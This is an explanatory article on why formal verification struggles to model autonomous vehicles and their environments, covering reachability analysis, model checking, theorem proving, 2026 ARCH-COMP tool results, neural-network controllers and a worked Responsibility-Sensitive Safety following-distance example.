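# Why formal methods struggle to model autonomous vehicles and their surroundings

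## What a proof about a vehicle needs

Formal verification means proving, mathematically or algorithmically, that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model allows. It is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs, circuits and machines as mathematical objects. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have applied it to device drivers, compilers, an operating-system kernel and some of the software on NASA's Mars rovers.

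Autonomous vehicles (cars, robots and aircraft that sense their surroundings and choose their own movements) seem good candidates for formal proof, because their failures can kill people and no test programme can cover every road in every condition. But most proofs about them so far cover only simple motion, a narrow set of conditions or a single component. Much of the difficulty is in writing the model, which must describe how the vehicle moves and what everything around it may do, in a form that a computer can analyse.

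### The inputs and the answer

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure as having three inputs: a model of the system, S, a model of the environment, E, and a property to check, Φ, called the specification. The verifier answers yes if S satisfies Φ when it runs in E, and no otherwise. A no normally comes with a counterexample, an execution of the model that ends in a violation of Φ. Some tools support a yes with a proof that others can inspect. For a self-driving car, Φ might be that the car keeps a minimum distance from every other object while moving.

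Adaptive cruise control illustrates each input. It holds a chosen speed on an empty road and follows a slower car at a safe distance. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan split the system into a plant (the physical car) and a controller (the software that picks the acceleration). They model the environment as another car that obeys Newton's laws and may change its acceleration at any time, and they treat sensor noise as a further unknown. Together, these form a closed loop in which the controller moves the car, the movement changes what the sensors measure, and the measurements change what the controller does next.

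The environment model usually has no probabilities. It sets limits on what may happen, and the proof must hold for everything within those limits. Formally, verification means showing that for every starting state x₀ in a set X₀ and every permitted input signal u, the output y = M(x₀, u) satisfies the specification. The problem is hard because the proof must cover all of these states and signals.

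### A thermostat

A thermostat model has most of the ingredients of a vehicle model and is small enough to work through by hand. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses one as its first example, where x is the temperature of a room. With the heater off, x changes at the rate −0.1x. With the heater on, it changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 and must come on by 18. It may go off once the temperature is above 21 and must go off by 22.

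The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In this example, it consists of the temperature and whether the heater is on. For a car, it would include at least position, speed and heading. The two rate equations are the dynamics, which determine how the state changes over time. This is a hybrid system because the temperature varies smoothly while the heater switches on and off. A car whose controller switches from cruising to braking is also a hybrid system.

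The switching rule doesn't fix exactly when the heater switches, so the model has infinitely many possible runs. Starting from 20 degrees, the room takes about 0.51 units of time to cool to 19 and about 1.05 to cool to 18, and the heater may come on at any moment in between. A simulation covers one of these moments, while the reachable set covers all of them and everything that can follow. Here, the reachable set is every temperature from 18 to 22 with the heater on or off. If the specification is that the room never drops below 15 degrees, no state in the reachable set violates it, so every run of the model is safe.

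Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for anything much more complicated than this. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. For the thermostat, a tool might return 17 to 23 degrees, which is still above 15. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set inside it. A method that works this way is sound, meaning it never classifies a model as safe when the model can fail.

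Over-approximation causes problems when the specification is tighter. If the room must never drop below 17.5 degrees, the thermostat complies, but the tool cannot confirm this because its computed range includes temperatures below that limit. A reported failure at 17.2 degrees would be a spurious counterexample, since the enlarged model allows that temperature but the thermostat cannot produce it. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) defends over-approximation because it can raise false alarms but cannot miss a real failure. A few false alarms are tolerable for a thermostat, but thousands may not be for a car in traffic.

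The thermostat model includes an environment, but it is implicit in the constants. With the heater off, x decays towards zero, which amounts to assuming that the outside temperature is always zero. If only the outside temperature is changed, to −40, the room settles at 10 degrees even with the heater running continuously, although the proof is still mathematically correct. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give a house-heating example that states the assumption explicitly. The outside temperature may lie anywhere between −20 and 50 °C and may change by at most 5 degrees an hour. They ask whether a room that starts at 27 degrees can ever fall to 10. Because the bounds are stated, anyone who wants to rely on the answer can at least compare them with the local weather.

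### Three ways to get a proof

Model checking is an exhaustive search through the states of a finite model. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, illustrates it with three small processes that share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the last resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. x can still leave the range 0 to 200, because a process can test its condition at one moment and act on it later. Suppose x is 200. The subtracting process checks that x is above 0, the resetting process sets x to 0, and the subtracting process then subtracts 1, leaving x at −1. A model checker finds this error because it tries every interleaving, including those a programmer would never think to test. Katoen reports that model checking critical parts of the Curiosity rover's software, such as the file system, exposed several subtle flaws of this type after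 145 code reviews. However, the number of states multiplies with each added variable. A car's position and speed also vary continuously, so someone must divide their ranges into cells before there is a finite set of states to search.

Theorem proving deduces a result from axioms, and software such as Isabelle or Coq checks each step. For a system that changes over time, the proof usually relies on an invariant, which is a set of states that the system can never leave. The range from 18 to 22 degrees is an invariant of the thermostat. The room starts inside this range, at 20. When the heater is off, the temperature can only fall, and the heater must come on at 18. When the heater is on, the temperature can only rise, and the heater must go off at 22. This argument holds for all time, and replacing 18 and 22 with variables would make it cover a whole family of thermostats. But someone had to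 think of the invariant. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan point out that theorem provers for hybrid systems, such as KeYmaera, often need a person to supply lemmas and choose a proof strategy when the automation gets stuck.

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, or an over-approximation of it, directly. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x, w), where w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a change in road slope, that can take any value in a bounded set W. The reachable set at time t contains every state that can be reached from some starting point in X₀ under some sequence of disturbances. The tools they survey work like a simulator that advances sets of states instead of single states. They start with a simple shape that encloses all the current possible states, compute one guaranteed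 to enclose all those possible a short step later, and repeat until they reach a chosen time horizon. If none of the shapes touches an unsafe state, the model is safe up to that horizon. Once the model exists, this needs little human help, which is a large part of its appeal for vehicles. However, no algorithm can settle every reachability question about hybrid systems, and the method can require a great deal of computation.

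### Proof, testing and falsification

Testing examines runs one at a time. Althoff and colleagues observe that industry relies mostly on simulation and testing, which are good at revealing unforeseen behaviour but give no guarantee because they cannot cover all possible scenarios. Falsification is similar to testing but more targeted. It searches, usually by simulation, for a starting state and an input signal that make the specification fail. Finding one such run is enough for falsification, but verification must show that the specification holds for all runs.

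A system may still be safe if a verifier finds no proof of safety, and it may still be dangerous if a falsifier finds no failure. People easily misread both results. Falsification has a big practical advantage because it does not need equations for the vehicle and can treat the whole system as a black box inside a simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, gives this as a reason to use falsification, since the complexity of autonomous systems often rules out formal verification.

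### Why it works for chips, compilers and kernels

Formal verification has a strong record in computing, including on Windows device drivers. Katoen cites a 2003 figure that bugs in third-party drivers caused 85 per cent of Windows XP crashes. Microsoft's model checker SLAM automatically checks whether a driver obeys the rules for calling the operating system. It found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers during the development of Windows 7.

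Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, allow a nearly controlled comparison of software with and without a proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which they found over three years by feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no case of wrong code being produced, after about six CPU-years of testing on its development version of early 2011.

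Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, always follows an abstract description of what the kernel should do. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

In all of these cases the thing under study is itself a text. Seshia and colleagues point out that in traditional applications S is precisely known, because it is a C program or a circuit in a hardware description language, and that modelling it is mainly a matter of leaving out irrelevant detail. The boundary with the environment is equally clear. A device driver interacts with its environment through a documented list of calls, and a compiler through the definition of a programming language. Nobody has to predict which calls will arrive, because the verifier can usually allow any sequence that the interface permits and still raise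 only a tolerable number of false alarms.

Even these proofs rest on assumptions. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by verifying its output, but according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume that the boot code, the assembly code and the parts that manage caches and address translation are correct. An older page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, adds that the proof about information leaks does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker learns secrets by measuring how long operations take. These gaps are real, but there are few of them, and engineers can check most of them by hand.

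There is no such list for a vehicle in traffic. S now includes tyres, brakes and a load that changes with every passenger. None of these has source code, so an engineer writes approximate equations for them and measures the constants. S may also include neural networks that recognise pedestrians, and nobody has a precise definition of correct behaviour for these networks. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even name all the variables of E that matter in a city's rush-hour traffic. They expect that allowing E to do anything, as is done for device drivers, would produce so many spurious error reports that verification would be useless in practice.

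The specification is also hard to write once it covers more than keeping a distance. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) reprints a list of 28 competencies that the California PATH project proposed for self-driving cars. Some, such as following the car ahead, translate fairly readily into distances and speeds. Others include making appropriate right-of-way decisions and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. Sifakis, who shared a Turing Award for his part in developing model checking, thinks it may be impossible to break the list down into formal properties.

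### What the proof covers

A proof shows that a model has certain properties, and the vehicle has them only as far as the model represents it accurately. Katoen lists this limitation among the drawbacks of model checking, and it applies equally to the other formal methods.

Sifakis asks that any property of the real system should also hold for a faithful model. This rules out models with behaviour that is impossible in the real system, and so protects against spurious counterexamples. A safety proof depends on the opposite requirement, that the model must allow everything the real vehicle and its surroundings can do. If it does, and every behaviour of the model is safe, then every behaviour of the vehicle is safe. Verification establishes that the model's behaviours are safe, but no theorem prover can settle whether the model allows everything that can happen, because that is a claim about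 the physical world.

Engineers can gather evidence that a model matches the real vehicle. Althoff and colleagues describe conformance checking, which tests whether a model with uncertain inputs and parameters accounts for all the recorded behaviour of the real system. Recordings can refute the model or support it, but they can't prove it correct, because the next drive may be different. An argument that includes a mathematical proof therefore still depends partly on testing.

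A model that allows for a wider range of behaviour by other vehicles covers more of what can happen, but it quickly requires impractically large gaps in traffic. If the model allows the car ahead to stop instantly, a provably safe gap must be at least the following car's full stopping distance, which is more than drivers usually leave on a busy motorway. If the model assumes that the car ahead can slow only as fast as good brakes allow, a much shorter gap is provably safe, but the proof doesn't cover the case where that car hits a stationary lorry and stops faster.

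## How much motion the tools can handle

Even a model without traffic needs equations for the vehicle's motion, and the choice of equations largely determines what a tool can prove. Tools handle linear equations well, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and inputs. A turning car's motion is nonlinear, and with nonlinear equations the same tools can usually handle only fewer variables, shorter periods and smaller ranges of starting states.

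### Where guaranteed answers end

A reachability question is decidable for a class of models if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every model in the class. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues looked for the point at which reachability stops being decidable for hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton, the standard mathematical form of a hybrid system, consists of a finite set of modes, a law of motion for each mode and rules for jumping between modes. The thermostat is a hybrid automaton with two modes.

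The easiest hybrid automata to analyse are timed automata, whose only variables are clocks that all advance at the same rate. In the more general rectangular automata, each variable may change at any rate within a fixed range, and the range may differ between modes. Henzinger and colleagues describe a water tank in which the level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on the position of a valve. They found an algorithm that decides reachability for rectangular automata if the model never compares two variables that have different rate ranges. The algorithm also requires that whenever a variable's rate range changes, the variable jumps to a new value that does not depend on the old one.

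The jump condition excludes most physical systems. The water level doesn't change immediately when somebody turns the valve, and neither does the room's temperature when the heater comes on or a car's speed when it switches from cruising to braking. The conditions can't be relaxed much, either. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is already undecidable for timed automata with one added stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause and resume. They showed that such automata can simulate any program that works with two counters, and no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

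Limiting the time makes reachability decidable for more models. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata even without the jump condition, provided that no variable ever decreases. If both positive and negative rates can occur, the problem is undecidable again. A braking car's speed decreases, so the decidable case does not cover it. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that even the decidable case is complete for the complexity class NEXPTIME, which means that the worst-case running time of any algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the model.

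Undecidability applies to whole classes of models, and a person can still settle an individual case, as with the thermostat. But a sound tool that accepts every model in an undecidable class must sometimes return "unknown" or fail to finish.

### One step of the computation

A car that weaves slightly about the middle of its lane can be modelled with two variables, the sideways offset y in metres and the sideways speed u in metres per second. The steering pulls the car back in proportion to the offset, so dy/dt = u and du/dt = −y. Both y and u can start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, so the starting states form a square on a graph of u against y. Every run of the model circles the centre of the graph and returns to its starting point after about 6.3 seconds, and the car never strays more than about 14 centimetres from the middle of the lane.

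Suppose a tool advances the whole square by an eighth of a cycle, or about 0.8 seconds. The exact result is the same square turned by 45 degrees. If the tool can store only upright boxes, it has to enclose the tilted square in an upright box with sides about 1.41 times as long as the square's. The corners of this box are states that the car cannot reach. The next step starts from the whole box, including those corners, and produces an even larger box.

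After eight steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the original. It now includes offsets of up to 1.6 metres, although the modelled car is back within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line at an offset of 0.85 metres, so the tool reports a lane departure that cannot happen. Shorter steps make this worse, because every step adds another enclosure. With very short steps, the box grows more than 500-fold in one cycle.

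Many tools remove this error by using better shapes called zonotopes, which in two dimensions are polygons whose opposite sides are equal and parallel. Linear equations turn a zonotope into another zonotope, so the tool doesn't need to enclose the tilted square, and after eight steps it has the original square back. It must still add a margin for the states the car passes through between steps, and another for any disturbance. Shorter steps shrink the first margin, and the second mostly covers states the car can actually reach.

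With nonlinear equations, the enclosure error returns. For example, a car with speed v, pointing at an angle ψ to the road, advances along the road at v cos ψ. Equations like this bend a set's straight edges into curves, which no zonotope fits exactly. Tools commonly replace the equations with a linear approximation around the middle of the current set, advance the set with that, and add a margin as large as the approximation's worst error. For a car that points roughly along the road, the linear approximation of cos ψ is 1. At 10 metres per second, if the heading is uncertain by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) either way, the error can add 5 centimetres to the position margin every second. Doubling the uncertainty roughly quadruples that figure, to 20 centimetres at 0.2 radians and 79 at 0.4.

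A larger margin at one step also leads to a larger margin at the next. A controller steers according to the car's position, so a wider range of positions produces a wider range of steering angles and headings, which the next approximation has to cover. The computed set can stay a reasonable size for several seconds and then grow within a few steps until it is useless. Mode switches add further error because part of the set may reach the switching threshold before the rest, and the tool then has to cut the set at the threshold and enclose the pieces.

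### How the work grows

When the set grows too large, the usual remedy is to split the starting box and analyse each piece separately. A piece half as wide has about a quarter of the margin. But halving the width in each of n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, and with finer splits the number of pieces grows even faster as n increases.

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives 10⁴ cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. A computer that checks a million cells a second would take a hundredth of a second for two variables and about 12 days for six. For the twelve variables that commonly describe a drone (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation), it would take about 30 billion years.

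Zonotopes avoid this growth as long as they don't need splitting, because the number of values needed to describe one grows only moderately with the number of variables. Linear models rarely need splitting but nonlinear ones often do, which is the main practical reason people who want a proof choose simple dynamics.

### A car in five equations

For cars, a common compromise is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on nonlinear dynamics, use a version of it as a benchmark for ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The state consists of the steering angle δ, the heading ψ, the speed v and the position (x, y):

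- dδ/dt = u₁ + w₁
- dψ/dt = (v / L) tan δ
- dv/dt = u₂ + w₂
- dx/dt = v cos ψ
- dy/dt = v sin ψ

L is the distance between the axles. The controller sets u₁, the rate at which the steering angle changes, and u₂, the acceleration. The disturbances w₁ and w₂ can take any value within fixed bounds. Three of the five equations multiply the speed by the tangent, sine or cosine of an angle, so even this simplified model is nonlinear.

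"Kinematic" means that the model describes the geometry of motion and leaves out forces. It assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points, without slipping. If L is 2.7 metres and the front wheel turns by 0.05 radians (just under 3 degrees), the model car follows a circle with a radius of 54 metres at any speed. At 10 metres per second, this takes a comfortable sideways acceleration of 1.9 m/s². The model car still follows the circle at 30 metres per second, although this takes 16.7 m/s², about 1.7 times gravity, and an ordinary car would slide off the bend.

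The equations don't include road friction, so dry asphalt and ice give the same result. They also omit load transfer, although braking shifts weight onto the front wheels and changes how well each tyre grips. They omit actuator delay too, so the modelled car reaches the commanded acceleration at once, whereas real brakes take time to build up pressure. An engineer can absorb small errors of these kinds by widening the bounds on w₁ and w₂, but must then work out how wide to make them, and wider bounds enlarge the reachable set. A model with tyre forces would need more state variables, such as sideways speed and rate of turn, and a strongly nonlinear relation between slip and grip.

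In the benchmark, the car follows a planned path through one traffic scenario. The tools must show that it hits nothing and that the controller never commands more steering or acceleration than the limits allow. The planned path adds five variables, for a total of ten. Three of the six tools in the category proved the car safe, in 32 to 573 seconds. The benchmark allows errors of at most 2 millimetres in the car's starting position and later position measurements, and at most 6 millimetres per second in its speed measurements, while even good satellite positioning is off by a centimetre or more.

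The tool JuliaReach produced the fastest of the three proofs, but its proof covers less than the other two. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time, so its developers treated them as unknown constants. The proof therefore allows for a steady push on the car but not for one that changes direction. Among the tools without a result, PRoTECT accepts only polynomials, so it cannot express the cosine. KeYmaera X completed its proof, but a software bug made the proof fail the final check.

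### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP's organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the tools. The proceedings, *ARCH26* (EasyChair, 2026), include separate categories for piecewise constant, linear and nonlinear dynamics, neural-network controllers, theorem proving and falsification.

Linear equations suit these methods, and the tools can handle some linear systems with many thousands of variables. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers two tools and eight benchmarks. One benchmark concerns the highest temperature at the centre of a heated block, with one variable for each point of a three-dimensional mesh. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, solved it with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes. A grid with 100 cells per variable would have had 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells. Neither tool solved the version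 with a million variables. The heat model is unusually easy for its size because it has no inputs or mode switches. But CORA also took only 27 seconds to solve a randomly generated system that its developers had not seen beforehand, with 5,000 state variables and five uncertain inputs.

Some of the linear benchmarks model vehicles. One models a car's powertrain, with up to 51 state variables, as it goes from maximum deceleration to maximum acceleration within two seconds, and both tools solved every version. Another models a platoon of three vehicles that may lose radio contact with each other. CORA and JuliaReach proved the strictest distance requirement, a limit of 30 metres, for a platoon that loses contact at fixed times. When contact can be lost at any moment, the strictest requirement they report has a looser limit of 42 metres. So even with linear motion, the tools prove a weaker guarantee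 when the environment is less predictable.

The largest model in the nonlinear category has 15 variables governed by differential equations and 27 algebraic equations that link them to the rest of a power grid. Only CORA solved it, in about five minutes. Another tool, DynIbex, covered half a second of the model's behavior out of the required five seconds.

Both categories include a spacecraft that approaches a target and may have to abort, which allows a rough comparison. For the linear version, with an abort between 120 and 145 minutes into the flight, CORA took 27 seconds and JuliaReach took 1.8 seconds. For the nonlinear version, with a slightly longer abort window, CORA took 37 seconds and JuliaReach took 61 seconds. The starting ranges and requirements differ somewhat, so these times do not isolate the effect of nonlinearity. They still suggest that the tools can handle a nonlinear model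 in reasonable time when it has four state variables and mild curvature.

The size of the starting box, the range of states a model can start from, can affect a tool's speed and precision as much as the equations do. Geretti and colleagues include a seven-variable model of enzyme activity with three sizes of starting box, the largest ten times as wide as the smallest. DynIbex took 12 seconds for the smallest box and half an hour for the largest, which its developers split into 64 pieces. The width of the measured variable's final range grew from 0.01 to 2.07. JuliaReach took about a second for each box, and its final range grew only tenfold.

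Experts also spend a lot of effort on individual problems. For a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables, CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 parts and inserted two artificial switching surfaces by hand to shrink the computed set. They write that without these, the set "would explode in size". A car maker's engineers would need the same skills, or a tool that does not require them.

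KeYmaera X, the theorem prover among the six tools, doesn't need a bounded box of starting states or a time limit. On a chemical reaction model, one symbolic proof covered all three parameter settings in 0.2 seconds, whereas the reachability tools took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours per setting. On the coupled oscillators, it proved only a simplified version for a tenth of a second of model time, using 54 million proof steps.

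#### Neural networks as controllers

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural-network controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) tested four tools on 12 benchmarks. At each control step, a tool has to compute a set containing every output the network might produce before it can compute the vehicle's next movement. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They take at most 12 numbers as input, so image-based controllers are far out of range.

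| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Simple car that drives to a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Robot that avoids an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it for both of two networks, two tools for one |
| Drone that climbs to a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not |
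| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The cruise-control benchmark is the closest to everyday driving. Its six variables are the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds.

The proof covers a specific situation. At the start, the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second (about 108 km/h), the car ahead travels at 32 to 32.2, and the gap is 79 to 100 metres, while the rule requires about 52. The car ahead then brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s², about a quarter as hard as emergency braking. When the proof ends after five seconds, the car ahead is still travelling at about 23 metres per second. The proof does not cover harder braking, or what happens when the car ahead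 keeps slowing down.

The drone example shows how much the set of starting states can shrink before a tool is able to complete a proof. The drone's six position and velocity variables each start within 0.4 of zero, which defines a box of possible starting states. CORA completed the proof for the whole box in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, split the box into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only for a box a hundred times narrower in each variable, so filling the original box would take 10¹² such boxes.

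A fast control loop is hard to verify even with few variables. In one benchmark, a network must balance a pole on a moving cart, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 commands in the ten seconds that the proof must cover. Each command adds more enclosure error. CORA solved the benchmark only after its developers cut each side of the starting box to 40 per cent of its length, which left less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

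The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. The obstacle benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on whole sets of states to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds on the other. This is probably the most useful result in the category for a manufacturer that is free to choose its controller, but it doesn't help with a controller that already exists.

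Small modelling choices can also reverse a result. In a pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and the same network fails when modelled that way. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each warning. Tools that cannot model every choice may assume that the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the worst. For one of the four starting climb rates, CORA proved the aircraft safe with the middle value but found a violation with the worst.

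Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the list of proved, refuted and open cases hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Several vehicles at once

Adding vehicles adds modes as well as variables. A hybrid automaton built by combining several others has a mode for every combination of their modes, so combining ten automata with four modes each gives about a million modes. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids building this combined automaton in full. The algorithm first ignores the motion and searches for a sequence of mode changes that would end in an unsafe mode. It then runs a reachability analysis along that sequence alone to check whether the motion permits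 it. The method applies to linear motion with bounded inputs.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for scenarios with several cars or drones. An engineer writes the vehicles' decision rules in Python and adds a map and a model of the sensors. In the paper's two-lane example, a car has three intentions (cruise, switch left, switch right) and four types of track it can follow, so it has 12 modes. Seven such cars would have up to 12⁷ (about 36 million) combined modes. Verse constructs only the modes that the reachable set enters. In a scenario with seven cars on five straight lanes, the reachable set entered 37 modes, and the analysis took 90 seconds on a laptop.

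The cars in these scenarios follow a bicycle model with four state variables. Between mode changes, each car moves independently of the others, so Verse can compute a separate reachable set for each one, and the total work is the sum of the work for each car rather than the product. Its usual engine, DryVR, estimates from sample runs how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. This estimate is a weaker basis for a guarantee than a bound derived from the equations.

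A proof for one road may not hold for another. In one scenario, Verse proved that three cars on straight lanes would always stay at least a metre apart. Li and colleagues then changed one line of code to make the lanes curved, and Verse found that the cars might come closer than that after a lane change.

Verse gains some of its speed by storing sets as upright boxes, which causes the same growth as in the lane-weaving example. On a gearbox benchmark with frequent impacts, its final set was 1,915 times as wide as the starting set, compared with 18 times for CORA and about twice for JuliaReach. Oversized sets also create extra work because they cross switching thresholds that the real vehicles never reach, and each crossing adds another branch to explore. In one three-car scenario on an imported road network, Verse explored 7 modes with the DryVR engine and 49 with NeuReach, which produced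 looser sets. The running time rose from 41 seconds to 33 minutes, although that includes time spent training NeuReach's neural networks.

In Verse, one vehicle can influence another only at a mode change. This suits a decision to change lane, but adaptive cruise control keeps adjusting the car's speed to the gap ahead, so each sensor reading would have to become a mode change. Li and colleagues compared that approach with putting the readings inside the equations of motion, using a small system with two variables and a controller that takes 100 readings a second. After one second, the reachable set was 105 times as wide as the starting set when each reading was a mode change, compared with 1.2 times when the readings were in the equations.

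## A worked example: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead

Following another car along a single lane is about the simplest task in driving. It involves no steering, the equations of motion are linear, and the safety proof takes a page of school algebra. But the proof assumes limits on braking, acceleration and reaction time, and some of these depend on things the car's sensors cannot detect. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this task in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to introduce Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules they devised at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

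RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, under a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. It does not try to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. The reading is based on five common-sense rules. The first is "do not hit someone from behind", and the others cover reckless cut-ins, right of way, limited visibility and crashes that a driver could avoid without causing another.

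### The formula, term by term

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when the front car brakes. RSS assumes that the front car brakes at no more than b₂, here 8 m/s². The rear car takes at most ρ seconds to react, here 1 second, and may accelerate at up to a, here 2 m/s², during that time. After that it brakes at b₁ or harder, here 4 m/s², until it stops. In the worst case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole second and then brakes at only 4 m/s².

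With v₁ for the rear car's speed and v₂ for the front car's, four distances determine the gap:

- At its original speed, the rear car covers v₁ρ during the response time, which is 25 metres.
- Its acceleration adds ½aρ², or 1 metre.
- The rear car is now travelling at v₁ + aρ, or 27 metres per second. Stopping from speed v at a constant rate b takes v²/2b, so it needs another 27²/8, or 91.1 metres.
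- The front car covers v₂²/2b₂ before it stops, which is 25²/16, or 39.1 metres.

The safe distance is the sum of the first three minus the last, or zero if the result is negative:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

This comes to about 78 metres, or 3.1 seconds of driving. The two-second rule that many drivers learn would give 50 metres.

Allowing for acceleration adds 14 metres to the gap. The acceleration term itself contributes only about 1 metre, but the extra 2 metres per second of speed lengthens the braking distance from 78 to 91 metres. Response time has an even larger effect. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes values with the same three acceleration limits and a response time of 0.3 seconds, which would reduce the gap to 50 metres.

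The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof must also show that they don't touch earlier. This follows from the assumption that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo calls the assumption crucial, and a rear car with very good brakes can violate it.

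### From one stop to a whole journey

The formula covers a single emergency, so RSS adds a rule for the whole journey, called the proper response, which sets out what the rear car must do whenever the gap falls below d. The car may keep accelerating within the limit for up to ρ seconds. It must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

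The proof divides the journey into stretches that each begin with a safe gap. While the gap stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to pass through an unsafe gap before touching. If the gap becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees that the proper response ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car stationary behind the front one. The next stretch then begins, and by induction the rear car never hits the front car, however long the journey.

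This argument doesn't require computing a reachable set, so it avoids the enclosure errors of the reachability tools. While the gap is safe, the car can also choose its speed by any method, including a neural network. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this as treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), uses a different braking profile in the same framework and applies it to cars with human drivers.

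With more than two cars, the rear car works out a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### The same gap on a wet road

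If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance from 27 m/s rises from 91 to 121.5 metres, and the required gap rises from 78 to about 108 metres.

If the rear car's software still uses a braking rate of 4 m/s² for that car, it will keep a gap of 78 metres and classify it as safe. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39 metres, which leaves the rear car 117 metres to stop. The rear car travels 26 of these before it starts to brake. Braking at 3 m/s² over the remaining 91 metres slows it only from 27 to 13.5 metres per second, so it hits the stationary car at almost 49 km/h.

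The theorem is still true, because it only covers cars that brake at 4 m/s² or harder. A cautious manufacturer could assume 3 m/s² everywhere, but its cars would leave a gap of 108 metres on dry roads too. With no limit on the front car's braking, the required gap would be the full stopping distance of 117 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They argue that regulators should set the parameters, and allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow.

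### Roohi and colleagues' benchmark

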